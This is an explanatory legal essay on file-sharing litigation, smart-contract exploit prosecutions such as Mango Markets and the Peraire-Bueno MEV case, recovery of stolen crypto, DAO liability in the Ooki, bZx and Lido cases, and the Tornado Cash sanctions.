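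The other option was to raise the penalty for users. The record companies had begun suing individuals in 2003, and after Grokster's win in 2004 the European Audiovisual Observatory expected them to shift further toward suing users. Judge Easterbrook wrote in 2005 that *Grokster* rested on the belief that people who post or download music are primary infringers. His court upheld an award of $22,500 for 30 songs against a woman who said she was sampling music before buying it. By 2008 the industry had pursued about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. If 20 million Americans were sharing music in those years, which is probably too low, the chance of a claim was under 0.2%, and at $4,000 a settlement the expected penalty was about $7. That was a weak deterrent when the alternative was a free record collection, even allowing for people who overestimate such risks.

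Closing a service had some effect. Surveys by NPD, a market research firm, found that the share of American internet users who got music from peer-to-peer services fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010, just after Wood's injunction shut Lime Wire. Some of Lime Wire's users moved to BitTorrent programs and others appear to have stopped. But the decline had begun before the injunction, while licensed download shops and then streaming were growing. American recorded-music revenue fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2015. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) gives a current figure of $17.7 billion, most of it from streaming, which is still well below the 1999 figure after inflation.

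The lawsuits probably contributed to this recovery indirectly. After 2005 nobody could openly raise money for a successor to Napster, so companies that wanted to offer every song had to buy licences. Their services could then be easier to use than the pirate ones. The remaining copying relies on software maintained by volunteers and on websites that move when a court blocks them. The labels had hoped that internet providers would take over as gatekeepers by cutting off repeat infringers, but since *Cox* a provider that declines faces much less legal risk from them.

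## Is it lawful to drain a smart contract if its code allows it?

File-sharing companies could argue that their users did the copying. People who drain a smart contract send the transactions themselves, and the ledger records each one. They can still argue that the program gave them the money. Two American judges have ruled for defendants who made a similar argument, but neither held that the code made the conduct lawful. Both found that prosecutors had charged fraud without proving a material misrepresentation.

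### The DAO and the open letter

An investor in The DAO could leave by moving their share of the fund into a new one. The contract paid out the share before it recorded the payment, so an investor could collect the same share repeatedly. On 17 June 2016 an unknown person did this and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a new fund. The DAO's own rules then locked the money there for several weeks, which gave others time to debate what had happened.

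The next day an open letter appeared, signed "The Attacker". The writer described the flaw as a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". They also said a law firm had advised that this complied with American criminal and tort law, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped take the ether back. The letter may have been a hoax, because its cryptographic signature did not verify and nobody has shown that the writer controlled the ether.

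The letter's legal argument was better than its tone suggests. Under the terms for investors on the DAO's website, the code on the blockchain set the terms, and no other document could add to them. That comes close to an agreement to accept the program's output as final, which a claim of permission requires. A court would still have had to decide whether people who accept code as their terms also accept its mistakes. Under contract law, one side often cannot profit from an error it knew the other had made.

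Within days, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether, intending to give it back. Under the permission claim, whatever the code allows is rightful, so the volunteers were as entitled to keep the money as the attacker was, which is an awkward result. The two withdrawals differed only in what people meant to do with the ether, which the code could not detect.

No court ruled on the letter's argument, because the fork made a ruling unnecessary. On 20 July 2016 the new version of Ethereum moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. The attacker kept the matching coins on Ethereum Classic, which were worth much less. The threatened lawsuit never came, perhaps because whoever brought it would have had to identify themselves in court.

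### How $10 million became $110 million

The permission claim reached an American jury in a case about Mango Markets, a DeFi exchange where users could trade and borrow against what they held. On 11 October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader in Puerto Rico, put about $5 million into each of two accounts on the exchange. One account then sold the other more than 480 million "perpetuals" on Mango's own token, MNGO, at about 3.8 cents each. Perpetuals are contracts that gain value for the buyer when a token's price rises and for the seller when it falls. At this point Eisenberg had only made an $18 million bet with himself, since one account would gain whatever the other lost.

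He then spent millions of dollars buying MNGO on the exchanges that Mango used to price the token. Few people traded it, so his purchases drove the price from about 4 cents to more than 50 cents in roughly half an hour. At 54 cents, the buying account showed a paper profit of about 50 cents on each of 480 million contracts, or $240 million. Mango's software counted that profit as collateral and let the account borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, which was most of what other users had deposited. The selling account had lost the same $240 million but held only $5 million, so Mango could not collect the money owed to the buying account. When Eisenberg stopped buying, the price collapsed and the collateral became nearly worthless.

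Eisenberg came forward within days and called the trades legal. Mango's token holders voted to let him keep part of the money if he returned about $67 million, and agreed not to seek a criminal investigation. Their vote did not bind the Justice Department, as one would expect from Goldsmith's account of mandatory law. Federal agents arrested Eisenberg that December.

At the trial in April 2024, the defence argued that Eisenberg broke no law because Mango allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Prosecutors replied that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

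### Why the judge set the verdict aside

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions, for two unrelated reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong venue. Prosecutors must generally bring a case in a district where some essential part of the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the links to New York that prosecutors offered, including a Mango user who lived in Poughkeepsie, were too weak. This part of the ruling did not acquit him of manipulating the market, so, as Bloomberg Law noted, the Justice Department could decide whether to prosecute the two charges again.

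Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. The offence requires a false representation, and prosecutors alleged two. They said that using a function labelled "borrow" implied that he meant to repay, and that offering his position as collateral implied that it was worth something. A promise can count as a false statement if the person making it never intends to keep it, but the judge found no evidence that borrowing on Mango carried any obligation to repay. Mango had no terms of service. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes him as writing that there was "just the word 'borrow'", which he said could as easily have been "access collateral". He rejected the second theory because the platform measured the collateral's value itself and Eisenberg made no false statement to it.

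Someone who pawns a watch and never comes back has not lied to the pawnbroker, because both sides know that the shop can keep the watch. Most DeFi lending works the same way, so it is doubtful that a borrower promises anything beyond the collateral. The theory about the collateral's value seems stronger, because Eisenberg had created the price that made the collateral look valuable. But that is usually called market manipulation in law, and the manipulation counts had failed for improper venue.

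Subramanian held only that the evidence in this trial did not prove one element of one offence. He did not hold that "code is law", or that a trade is lawful whenever a program executes it. A similar case involving an exchange whose terms required repayment could easily come out differently. The ruling is also less specific to crypto than it looks. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) groups it with two other decisions. In cases of this kind the manipulation consists only of trading, so prosecutors look for an implied misrepresentation or a duty that one trader owes another.

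The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Williams v. United States* (1982), a case that did not involve computers. A man had passed bad cheques between banks to create balances with no real money behind them. The Court held that he had not made a "false statement", because a cheque is an order to pay and asserts no fact. Two years later, Congress passed a bank fraud statute that covers such schemes. Legislatures usually respond with a new statute when a defendant successfully argues that conduct like this falls outside a legal category.

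Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" plainly conveys an intent to repay, and that the judge had ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers that they owed interest and had to keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. They added that banks also use programs to approve loans, and that people controlled Mango's algorithm and paused the platform once they saw what Eisenberg had done. This last point is probably the most important, because fraud law has long treated a lie to a bank's loan software as a lie to the bank. Eisenberg was serving four years for an unrelated offence when prosecutors filed the brief. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

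### The brothers who baited the bots

The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno tested what counts as a lie to a program. Their case depends on how Ethereum adds transactions to its ledger. Computers called validators take turns proposing the next block of transactions, and whoever arranges a block can profit from the order of the trades in it. Traders call this profit maximum extractable value (MEV). In a "sandwich", an automated trader spots someone's pending purchase, buys the same token just before it and sells just after, once the victim's purchase has raised the price.

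Most validators leave the arranging of transactions to specialists called builders, through open-source software named MEV-Boost. An intermediary called a relay holds the contents of a builder's block until the validator signs the block's header, a summary of the block. The signature is meant to commit the validator to the block before it sees the contents, because a validator that saw them first could steal the builder's trades.

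In April 2023 the brothers, who ran their own validators, placed eight bait transactions for sandwich bots to trade around. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), the validator then signed a header with zeros in two important fields. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents, so the brothers could replace the bait with their own trades. The bots had already committed to buying tokens that hardly anyone traded. In one example from the trial, a bot had swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens. The bots' owners lost about $25 million in about 12 seconds.

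Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit money laundering. They treated the bait transactions and the false signature as misrepresentations. They also argued that the brothers had posed as "honest validators", whom other participants could expect to propose the block they had signed for.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, attacked this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. It argued that in blockchain design, "honest" describes a validator that follows the protocol's mathematical rules, whatever its motives. Ethereum automatically takes part of a validator's deposit if it signs two conflicting blocks, a penalty called slashing, which the brothers' validator had paid. The bots' owners were MEV traders too, the group argued, and had put so much money at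 risk only to profit from ordinary users. It also objected that prosecutors wanted to invent a duty. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for not having working radios when only some of the industry used them. Coin Center replied that Hand was at least following a trend, whereas a duty of fair dealing among MEV traders would contradict what those traders do.

The brief's strongest argument is about fair notice. Ethereum had adopted its current system of validators only seven months before the trades, and people were still working out what they owed one another. But the brief goes too far in claiming that Ethereum "has already adjudicated" the conduct, because a fixed penalty for signing two blocks does not settle who owns the $25 million. MEV-Boost is also separate from Ethereum's core rules, so someone could obey those rules and still deceive the relay. Coin Center notes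 that the community debated a fork after The DAO attack but not after these trades, and takes this as a sign that the brothers broke no rules. But The DAO's attacker had not broken Ethereum's core rules either.

After three weeks of highly technical evidence and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). In December, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, filed a brief arguing that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation and that the government was trying to get around that requirement.

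Clarke acquitted the brothers on all counts on 16 November 2026, largely on that ground. She wrote that the false header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", so it was not material. The scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but Ethereum was "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The laundering charge failed too, because there were no proceeds of fraud to launder. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she added that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or amounted to an uncharged crime.

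To prove materiality, prosecutors do not normally have to show that a victim relied on a lie, only that the lie was capable of influencing the decision. A forged pass shown to a guard who never looks at passes could still have influenced him, since he might have looked that day. But a program responds in a fixed way, so if it never reads a field, nothing in that field can influence it, and "capable of influencing" means nearly the same as "did influence". This makes her ruling more defensible than it first appears, provided that the program is the recipient whose decision matters. If the relay's operators are the relevant recipients instead, they would very probably have cared about the false header.

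As a result, fraud law gives the least protection to software that checks the least. A convincing forgery would have been a material lie if the relay had checked the two fields and accepted it, but the relay checked nothing. Operators can gain more protection by checking more and by publishing terms of use, whose absence counted against the government in both New York cases.

Clarke's ruling is also more final than Subramanian's, although both judges found the prosecution's evidence insufficient. The government may appeal when a judge overturns a guilty verdict, because winning would only restore the verdict. If a judge acquits after a hung jury, winning an appeal would lead to a second trial, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the rule against double jeopardy forbids such an appeal.

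### A vending machine in Paris

A French court had already accepted something closer to the permission claim. In February 2023 someone took about $8.5 million from Platypus, a DeFi exchange. He borrowed against a deposit, then took the deposit back through an emergency withdrawal function that did not properly account for the unpaid loan. His own program also contained an error, which left most of the money stuck in it. French police soon arrested two brothers. The one who carried out the withdrawal admitted it, but said he was an ethical hacker who had hoped to return the money for a fee.

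The Paris criminal court acquitted both men in December 2023. Prosecutors had mainly charged them with fraudulent access to a computer system and obtaining property by deception. The court reasoned that using the contract was not fraudulent access, because it was open to everyone, and that calling a function it offered was not deception. The judge compared the contract to a vending machine that gives out more than the customer has paid for. French judges must read criminal statutes strictly, much as American judges apply lenity. The ruling left Platypus free to try a civil claim. It was a trial court decision, and French prosecutors can appeal an acquittal and have the facts tried again.

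The High Court of Australia drew the opposite conclusion about a similar machine in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man whose bank account was closed withdrew $200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check his account. He argued the bank had consented, because it had programmed the machine to pay anyone with a card and the right PIN. The judges upheld his conviction for larceny. They said the machine could not give the bank's consent, and the bank had never agreed to pay someone without an account.

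Both decisions can be right, because they concern different elements. Deception depends on what the defendant communicated, and a person who takes what a faulty machine hands over may have communicated nothing false. That person may still have committed theft, which depends on whether the owner consented, because a machine's output is weak evidence of consent. American federal law has no general offence of theft from private owners, so federal prosecutors tend to charge wire fraud or CFAA violations. That helps explain why a defendant can take $25 million without a recognised right to it and still win.

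### Defendants who lost

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer in New York, pleaded guilty to computer fraud in December 2023 without testing these arguments at trial. In July 2022 he had taken about $9 million from a crypto exchange by feeding its contract false price data, so that it paid him unearned fees. He offered to return most of the money if the exchange did not go to the police. Weeks after the first theft, he took about $3.6 million from Nirvana Finance by buying its token at a price that should have risen as he bought but did not, then selling it back for more. He was sentenced to three years in prison in April 2024. Prosecutors called his conviction the first for hacking a smart contract.

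The two attacks would fare differently under Clarke's reasoning. The exchange's contract used Ahmed's false prices to calculate what it paid him, so they clearly influenced it. At Nirvana he exploited a bad formula and seems to have submitted nothing false, which is closer to Eisenberg's position. His guilty plea covered both attacks and avoided a trial, so no judge had to decide whether either argument would have worked.

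Some juries decide these cases quickly. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that in October 2026 a Manhattan federal jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering for stealing more than $53 million from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance. Judge Clarke acquitted the Peraire-Buenos in the same district a month later.

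These rulings will probably affect Medjedovic's prosecution in the neighbouring district in Brooklyn. No district judge's opinion binds another, but a Second Circuit decision on the appeal in Eisenberg's case would bind both courts. If the Second Circuit upholds the acquittal, Medjedovic can argue that he too sent real trades to a program that worked out its own prices. Prosecutors will answer that he designed his trades to make the contracts calculate false values. On their account the trades did influence the program, so Clarke's ruling helps him less than Subramanian's does.

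The rest of the indictment depends much less on the code. Prosecutors say that after about $49 million left KyberSwap in November 2023, Medjedovic demanded control of the whole project in return for giving back half of the money. They also say that when a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, froze roughly $500,000, he agreed to pay about $80,000 to an undercover agent posing as a programmer to release it.

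### Getting the money back

Victims usually care more about recovering their money than about a conviction, and civil claims have elements that are easier to prove. A claim that someone received money by mistake, or holds property that belongs to another, does not require proof of a lie. A victim can also ask a court to freeze assets before proving the claim. This matters because a thief can move tokens in seconds. In December 2021 an Ontario judge ordered Medjedovic to hand the disputed Indexed Finance tokens to a neutral custodian until the court could decide who owned them. He did not comply, and the judge issued the warrant for his arrest. Only he had the private keys, so the order had little effect without his cooperation.

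A court order is more effective against someone who controls the software. In February 2022 a hacker took about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge, and later placed some of it in automated vaults run by a service called Oasis. A year later the High Court in London ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve those assets, then worth about $225 million. Oasis did so using its administrative powers over its own contracts. It said this was possible only because of a previously unknown vulnerability in how those powers worked, so the order in effect required Oasis to exploit a flaw in its own product to take assets from a customer's vault.

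Project operators also recover or freeze funds without going to court. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller network related to Ethereum, forked to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the exchange Balancer, the same remedy used on a larger scale after the attack on The DAO. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at any address. Operators who use such powers take a legal risk, as when Quoine, a Singapore exchange, lost a lawsuit after it reversed a customer's trades on its own authority.

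Failing to act is also risky. On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Investigators linked the theft to North Korea. The attackers had tricked people who held Drift's administrative keys into approving transactions in advance, so the code accepted genuine signatures from people who did not know what they had signed. The attackers then moved more than $200 million of the proceeds, over several hours, through a bridge run by Circle, the issuer of the digital dollar USDC. Circle did not freeze the money. Circle says it freezes assets when the law requires it to. Drift users sued Circle for not stopping the transfers.

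Later that month attackers made a bridge used by Kelp DAO release about $292 million in unbacked tokens. They used many of these as collateral to borrow real ether, mostly from the lending service Aave, so the economic result was close to Mango's. Part of the ether was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's elected security council used its emergency powers to move about 30,766 ether, worth some $71 million, into a wallet that only a vote of the network's token holders could open.

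Victims of North Korean terrorism who held unpaid American judgments against North Korea then served notice on Arbitrum's DAO to hold the ether for them. Aave answered that a thief does not own what he steals. The claimants' lawyers argued that the ether had been obtained by fraud, not theft. That difference can matter a great deal in property law, because a thief gets no title, whereas someone who obtains property by fraud gets a title that lasts until the victim cancels it. In May a federal judge in Manhattan let the ether move to Aave's control while the claims against it continued. The dispute raises the same question as Eisenberg's appeal, which is whether a person who presses "borrow" and never means to repay has borrowed anything.

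## Who can be sued when a project says nobody runs it?

Prosecutors could name Avraham Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers once they knew who had sent the transactions. It is harder to decide who is legally responsible for a DeFi platform itself. If the platform operates without a licence or loses its users' money, its founders may say they handed it over to its community and nobody runs it now. American courts have mostly rejected this argument, but only in early rulings, and they disagree about which community members might have to pay.

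### How a DAO makes decisions

A DAO issues governance tokens, which people can usually trade like any other cryptocurrency, and typically counts one vote per token rather than one per person. Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, had a fairly typical process. Members discussed an idea on an online forum, then usually held a non-binding poll called a "snapshot vote". If the idea looked popular, token holders cast binding votes on the blockchain. In separate votes, they changed the DAO's name and used its treasury to compensate users who had lost money to thieves.

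The votes mattered because they determined how the DAO used its administrator keys. Whoever controls such keys can change the platform's code, pause trading and move the funds in its smart contracts.

The founders of a project like Ooki DAO might reasonably expect nobody to be liable. A company has directors, an address and usually an agent who accepts legal papers, but Ooki DAO had no address, and most of its members were known only by their digital wallets. Each member could say that their votes had decided nothing, and the founders could say they had given up control.

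The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments in the United States, considered an early version of this structure in its July 2017 report on The DAO. It concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, and that an unincorporated organisation selling them had to follow the same rules as a company. It wrote that automating some functions with code "does not remove conduct from the purview of the U.S. federal securities laws". The SEC brought no case, so no court tested its view.

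The SEC gave little weight to the investors' votes because curators chosen by the project's founders decided which proposals could reach a vote, and the investors were too scattered and anonymous to organise. In its view, they had about as much control as ordinary shareholders. This finding helped the investors, because securities law protects people who depend on someone else's management. It left open what would happen to token holders who had real control.

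### Ooki DAO and the chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner controlled bZeroX LLC, which launched the platform in June 2019 as the bZx Protocol. A trader could put up ether as collateral and open a position that returned, for example, five times any rise in ether's price. US law generally allows firms to offer such trades to ordinary customers only on a regulated exchange. Firms that take the orders and the collateral must also register and check who their customers are, but bZeroX met none of these requirements.

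In August 2021 the company transferred its administrator keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. Kistner had explained the plan on a call with the project's community. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes him as saying that if regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". After the transfer, the platform kept offering the same trades and collecting fees.

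On 22 September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar trading, announced that the old company, bZeroX, and its founders, Bean and Kistner, would pay $250,000 to settle, and that the agency was suing the new DAO, Ooki DAO (CFTC, 2022). It held the founders liable for what the company had done and, as members of the DAO, for what the DAO had done since.

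A lawsuit cannot proceed until the defendant has received the papers, a step lawyers call service. The CFTC could not find an address or an authorised agent for the DAO, so it sent the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the forum. Judge William Orrick (2022) ruled in October that this was enough. Four outside groups then asked him to reconsider: LeXpunK (a group of lawyers and programmers), the DeFi Education Fund, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO is a technology and that suing one is like suing the internet.

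Orrick rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The CFTC could have sued bZeroX over its use of the keys, and he saw no reason it could not sue the group that now controlled them. California law recognises an unincorporated association when people with a common purpose act under a common name and fairness requires treating them as an entity. Orrick thought fairness did require it, because the platform was allegedly operating illegally and "someone must be responsible".

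The outside groups also cited cases in which street gangs did not count as associations because they had no lawful purpose. Orrick pointed out that running a trading platform is lawful if its operators follow the rules, and that the groups themselves had praised DeFi's social benefits.

His reasoning depends heavily on the keys, so it would be hard to apply to software that nobody can change, such as the core contracts of Tornado Cash, or to an AI agent that no known person controls.

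The best evidence on service was that the DAO's members knew about the lawsuit. After the CFTC posted its notice, they discussed the case on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond. Orrick also relied on a 2002 appeals court decision that let a claimant serve a company by email because the company had set up its business so that people could contact it only that way. As a precaution, he made the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner personally after its lawyers told him that both still held tokens.

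### What the default judgment leaves open

Nobody came forward to defend Ooki DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, which is that anyone who appeared for the DAO would show that they belonged to it and might then owe its debts.

In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond. He imposed the maximum penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, a total of $643,542. He also permanently banned the DAO from trading in regulated commodity markets and from registering with the CFTC.

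The most practical part of the court's *Judgment* (2023) was an order for the DAO to take down the web pages that offered the trades. Orrick also ordered any American web host or domain registrar that learned of the ruling to do the same for pages it controlled. The smart contracts would remain on Ethereum, where a skilled user could presumably still reach them. But most customers use a website, and courts can find the companies that host it.

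The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting" and highlighted the holding that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. That is a stretch, because in a default judgment the judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge Orrick explicitly declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed findings of fact. When the outside groups disputed that token holders really controlled the platform, he referred to his earlier ruling on service, which had relied on the CFTC's allegations.

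Four well-funded groups briefed the legal question, so it was argued more fully than in most default cases. Other judges need not follow Orrick's reading of "person", but they may well find it persuasive, since the statute expressly includes associations. But Orrick did not decide whether any individual token holder must pay. He noted that the CFTC had chosen to sue the organisation, and said it was unclear whether the agency could make holders cover a penalty meant to come from the DAO's treasury. Bean and Kistner did accept personal liability, but as Paul Hastings' *Voter Beware* points out, they did so in a settlement and not after a court ruling.

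### Becoming a partner by accident

Members face a bigger risk from partnership law. Under California's statute, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Most states have the same rule. Two friends who run a food stall and share the takings are partners even if they don't know it. They can avoid this by forming a company or another registered entity.

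Unless they agree otherwise, partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, so a creditor can pursue any of them for the whole amount. A partner who puts in $500 might owe millions, whereas a shareholder who puts the same amount into a company can normally lose only that. However, creditors generally have to exhaust the partnership's own assets first, and new partners are not personally liable for debts from before they joined. A partner who pays more than their share can claim the excess from the others, but that is of little use if the others are anonymous.

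The first court to apply this rule to a DAO did so in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which involved the same project. In November 2021 a hacker sent a bZx developer a Word document containing malicious software, obtained the developer's private key, and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence.

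The defendants said that the platform was "non-custodial" because users kept control of their own assets. Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California found the distinction meaningless when one developer's key gave access to everyone's funds. He also held, in his *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2023), that the users had plausibly alleged that the token holders were a general partnership. The platform ran margin trading and lending for profit. Holders could propose and vote on hiring, spending and policy, and could vote to pay themselves from the treasury, much as a company pays dividends.

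The defendants answered that holders had only narrow voting rights and had never agreed to share losses. Burns replied that partners need not control every part of a business, and that under California law an agreement to share profits normally implies sharing losses. The defendants also called the result a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns noted that the project had chosen not to register as a company with limited liability, and he quoted Kistner's remarks on the call. Kistner had meant to put the platform beyond regulators' reach, but his words helped the users argue that token holders were personally liable.

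Burns reasoned that anyone who held the token was a partner. He dismissed the claims against the founders' two companies because the users had not alleged that either company held tokens or shared in running the DAO. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, but for a different reason. The investors Hashed and AGE stayed in the case because the users alleged that both had taken part in decisions, which required holding tokens.

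### Lido and its investors

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* tested the theory against much richer defendants. Lido pools customers' ether and stakes it, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Lido's DAO raised its first capital mainly by selling LDO tokens to the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Andrew Samuels later bought LDO on an exchange, sold at a loss, and sued in December 2023, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. The defendants included Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz as alleged partners in the DAO. Both firms had argued in the Ooki case that a DAO could not be sued in this way.

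In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco let most of the case go ahead. Samuels alleged, among other things, that Lido had more than 70 employees and that the investors had helped to govern it, according to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged a general partnership that included the three large investors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance or said it would.

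Chhabria's test is narrower than Burns's. Robot had bought tokens too, and on Burns's reasoning that would have been enough to make it a partner. Taken literally, Burns's rule would also have made Samuels a partner in the organisation he was suing, for as long as he held his tokens.

To show that LDO is a security, Samuels has to argue that buyers like him relied on other people's efforts, much as the SEC said of investors in The DAO. To hold the investment firms liable as partners, he also has to show that they were among the people making those efforts. The two positions are compatible if token holders differ enough in how much they do, and Chhabria's focus on participation lets a court make that distinction.

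The ruling tested only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claim, so it did not settle who Lido's partners are. JD Supra's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* reports that Chhabria said partners can change the default rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the evidence would show the partnership's exact contours. The parties expected to seek summary judgment in 2026, but no summary judgment ruling appears to have come by early December.

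### Should a small voter have to pay?

Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said the Lido decision could make people who merely post in a forum liable for one another's actions, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. This probably overstates the ruling, since the firms that remained in the case had allegedly done far more than post. But Chhabria did not say how much participation is enough to make someone liable, so small holders have some reason to worry.

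CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented when the agency acted against Ooki. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022), she agreed that a DAO must obey the law but objected to defining its members as everyone who had voted. She imagined two people who hold the same token during a single vote on something unrelated to trading rules. Under that definition, only the one who votes would become liable for the DAO's violations. Someone who votes for the DAO to start obeying the law would become liable too.

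The investment firm Haun Ventures warns in *New Rules for a New Thing* that if frightened holders stop voting, a DAO may be unable to fix a security flaw, because many DAOs require a minimum number of votes to change anything. Orrick avoided Mersinger's distinction between voters and non-voters by suggesting that people who never vote still belong to the DAO, but this leaves passive holders worse off.

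Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting the DAO's violations, which requires knowledge of the wrongdoing and intentional help. That standard fits the founders well and would exclude someone who had only voted on a new logo. Her rule seems better for government penalties, because punishment should depend on what a person knew and did. It would help the bZx users less, because they accused the project of negligence, and few token holders would have knowingly contributed to that.

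So far, claimants have pursued founders and investment firms because they are easier to identify and have more money. Small holders may take some comfort from this, but it does not protect them legally.

State statutes offer firmer protection, and JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions those in Wyoming and Utah. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company, so members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. Reyes and her co-authors criticised the law for letting a smart contract manage a business. In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, a form for groups of at least 100 members. It may earn money but cannot pay its members dividends. Token holders of Uniswap, a large DeFi exchange, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

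A member can still be liable for their own wrongdoing under these statutes, and the DAO itself can still be sued. A Wyoming DAO company must also keep a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. Bean and Kistner could have protected their token holders by registering such a company, but the CFTC could then have served its agent instead of using the chat box.

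## Are programmers responsible for what others do with software they cannot stop?

Judge Orrick held Ooki DAO responsible for its platform largely because its members controlled the keys. The developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, gave up the keys to its central contracts in 2020, but American and Dutch authorities still pursued the program and its developers, with mixed results. Each case depended on a different legal element, and control mattered a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

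### How a mixer works

Anyone can read Ethereum's ledger. It shows addresses instead of names, but someone who connects one address to a person can trace that person's other payments. A mixer breaks the link between payments. A Tornado Cash user sends a fixed amount, say 100 ether, to a smart contract called a pool, which holds identical deposits from many people. The user receives a secret code and later presents it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't match them. The method fails if there is only one depositor and works better as more people join.

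The new address needs some ether to pay the network's transaction fee, but sending it any would recreate the connection. Intermediaries called relayers solve this by paying the fee and deducting it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal.

Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) distinguishes mutable smart contracts, which their managers can change or disconnect, from immutable ones, which nobody can change or disconnect. Making a contract immutable is irreversible. Tornado Cash's developers could at first change its pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power over at least 20 contracts, including the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

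The developers could not stop the pools, but they had not given up everything, and people still ran and profited from other parts of the service. A separate contract that could be changed kept a register of relayers and collected a fee on most relayed withdrawals. The fee went to people who had locked up the project's token, TORN, to vote in its DAO. Most users also relied on a website.

### Can the Treasury sanction a program?

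On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the department said that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers. The three thefts it listed total about $559 million. The $7 billion appears to be the total that had ever passed through the mixer, including lawful deposits.

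The sanctions barred Americans from using the pools, and people with money already inside had to ask OFAC for a licence to take it out. Six users sued, with funding from the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Another started using it after learning that someone had linked his crypto activity to his home address.

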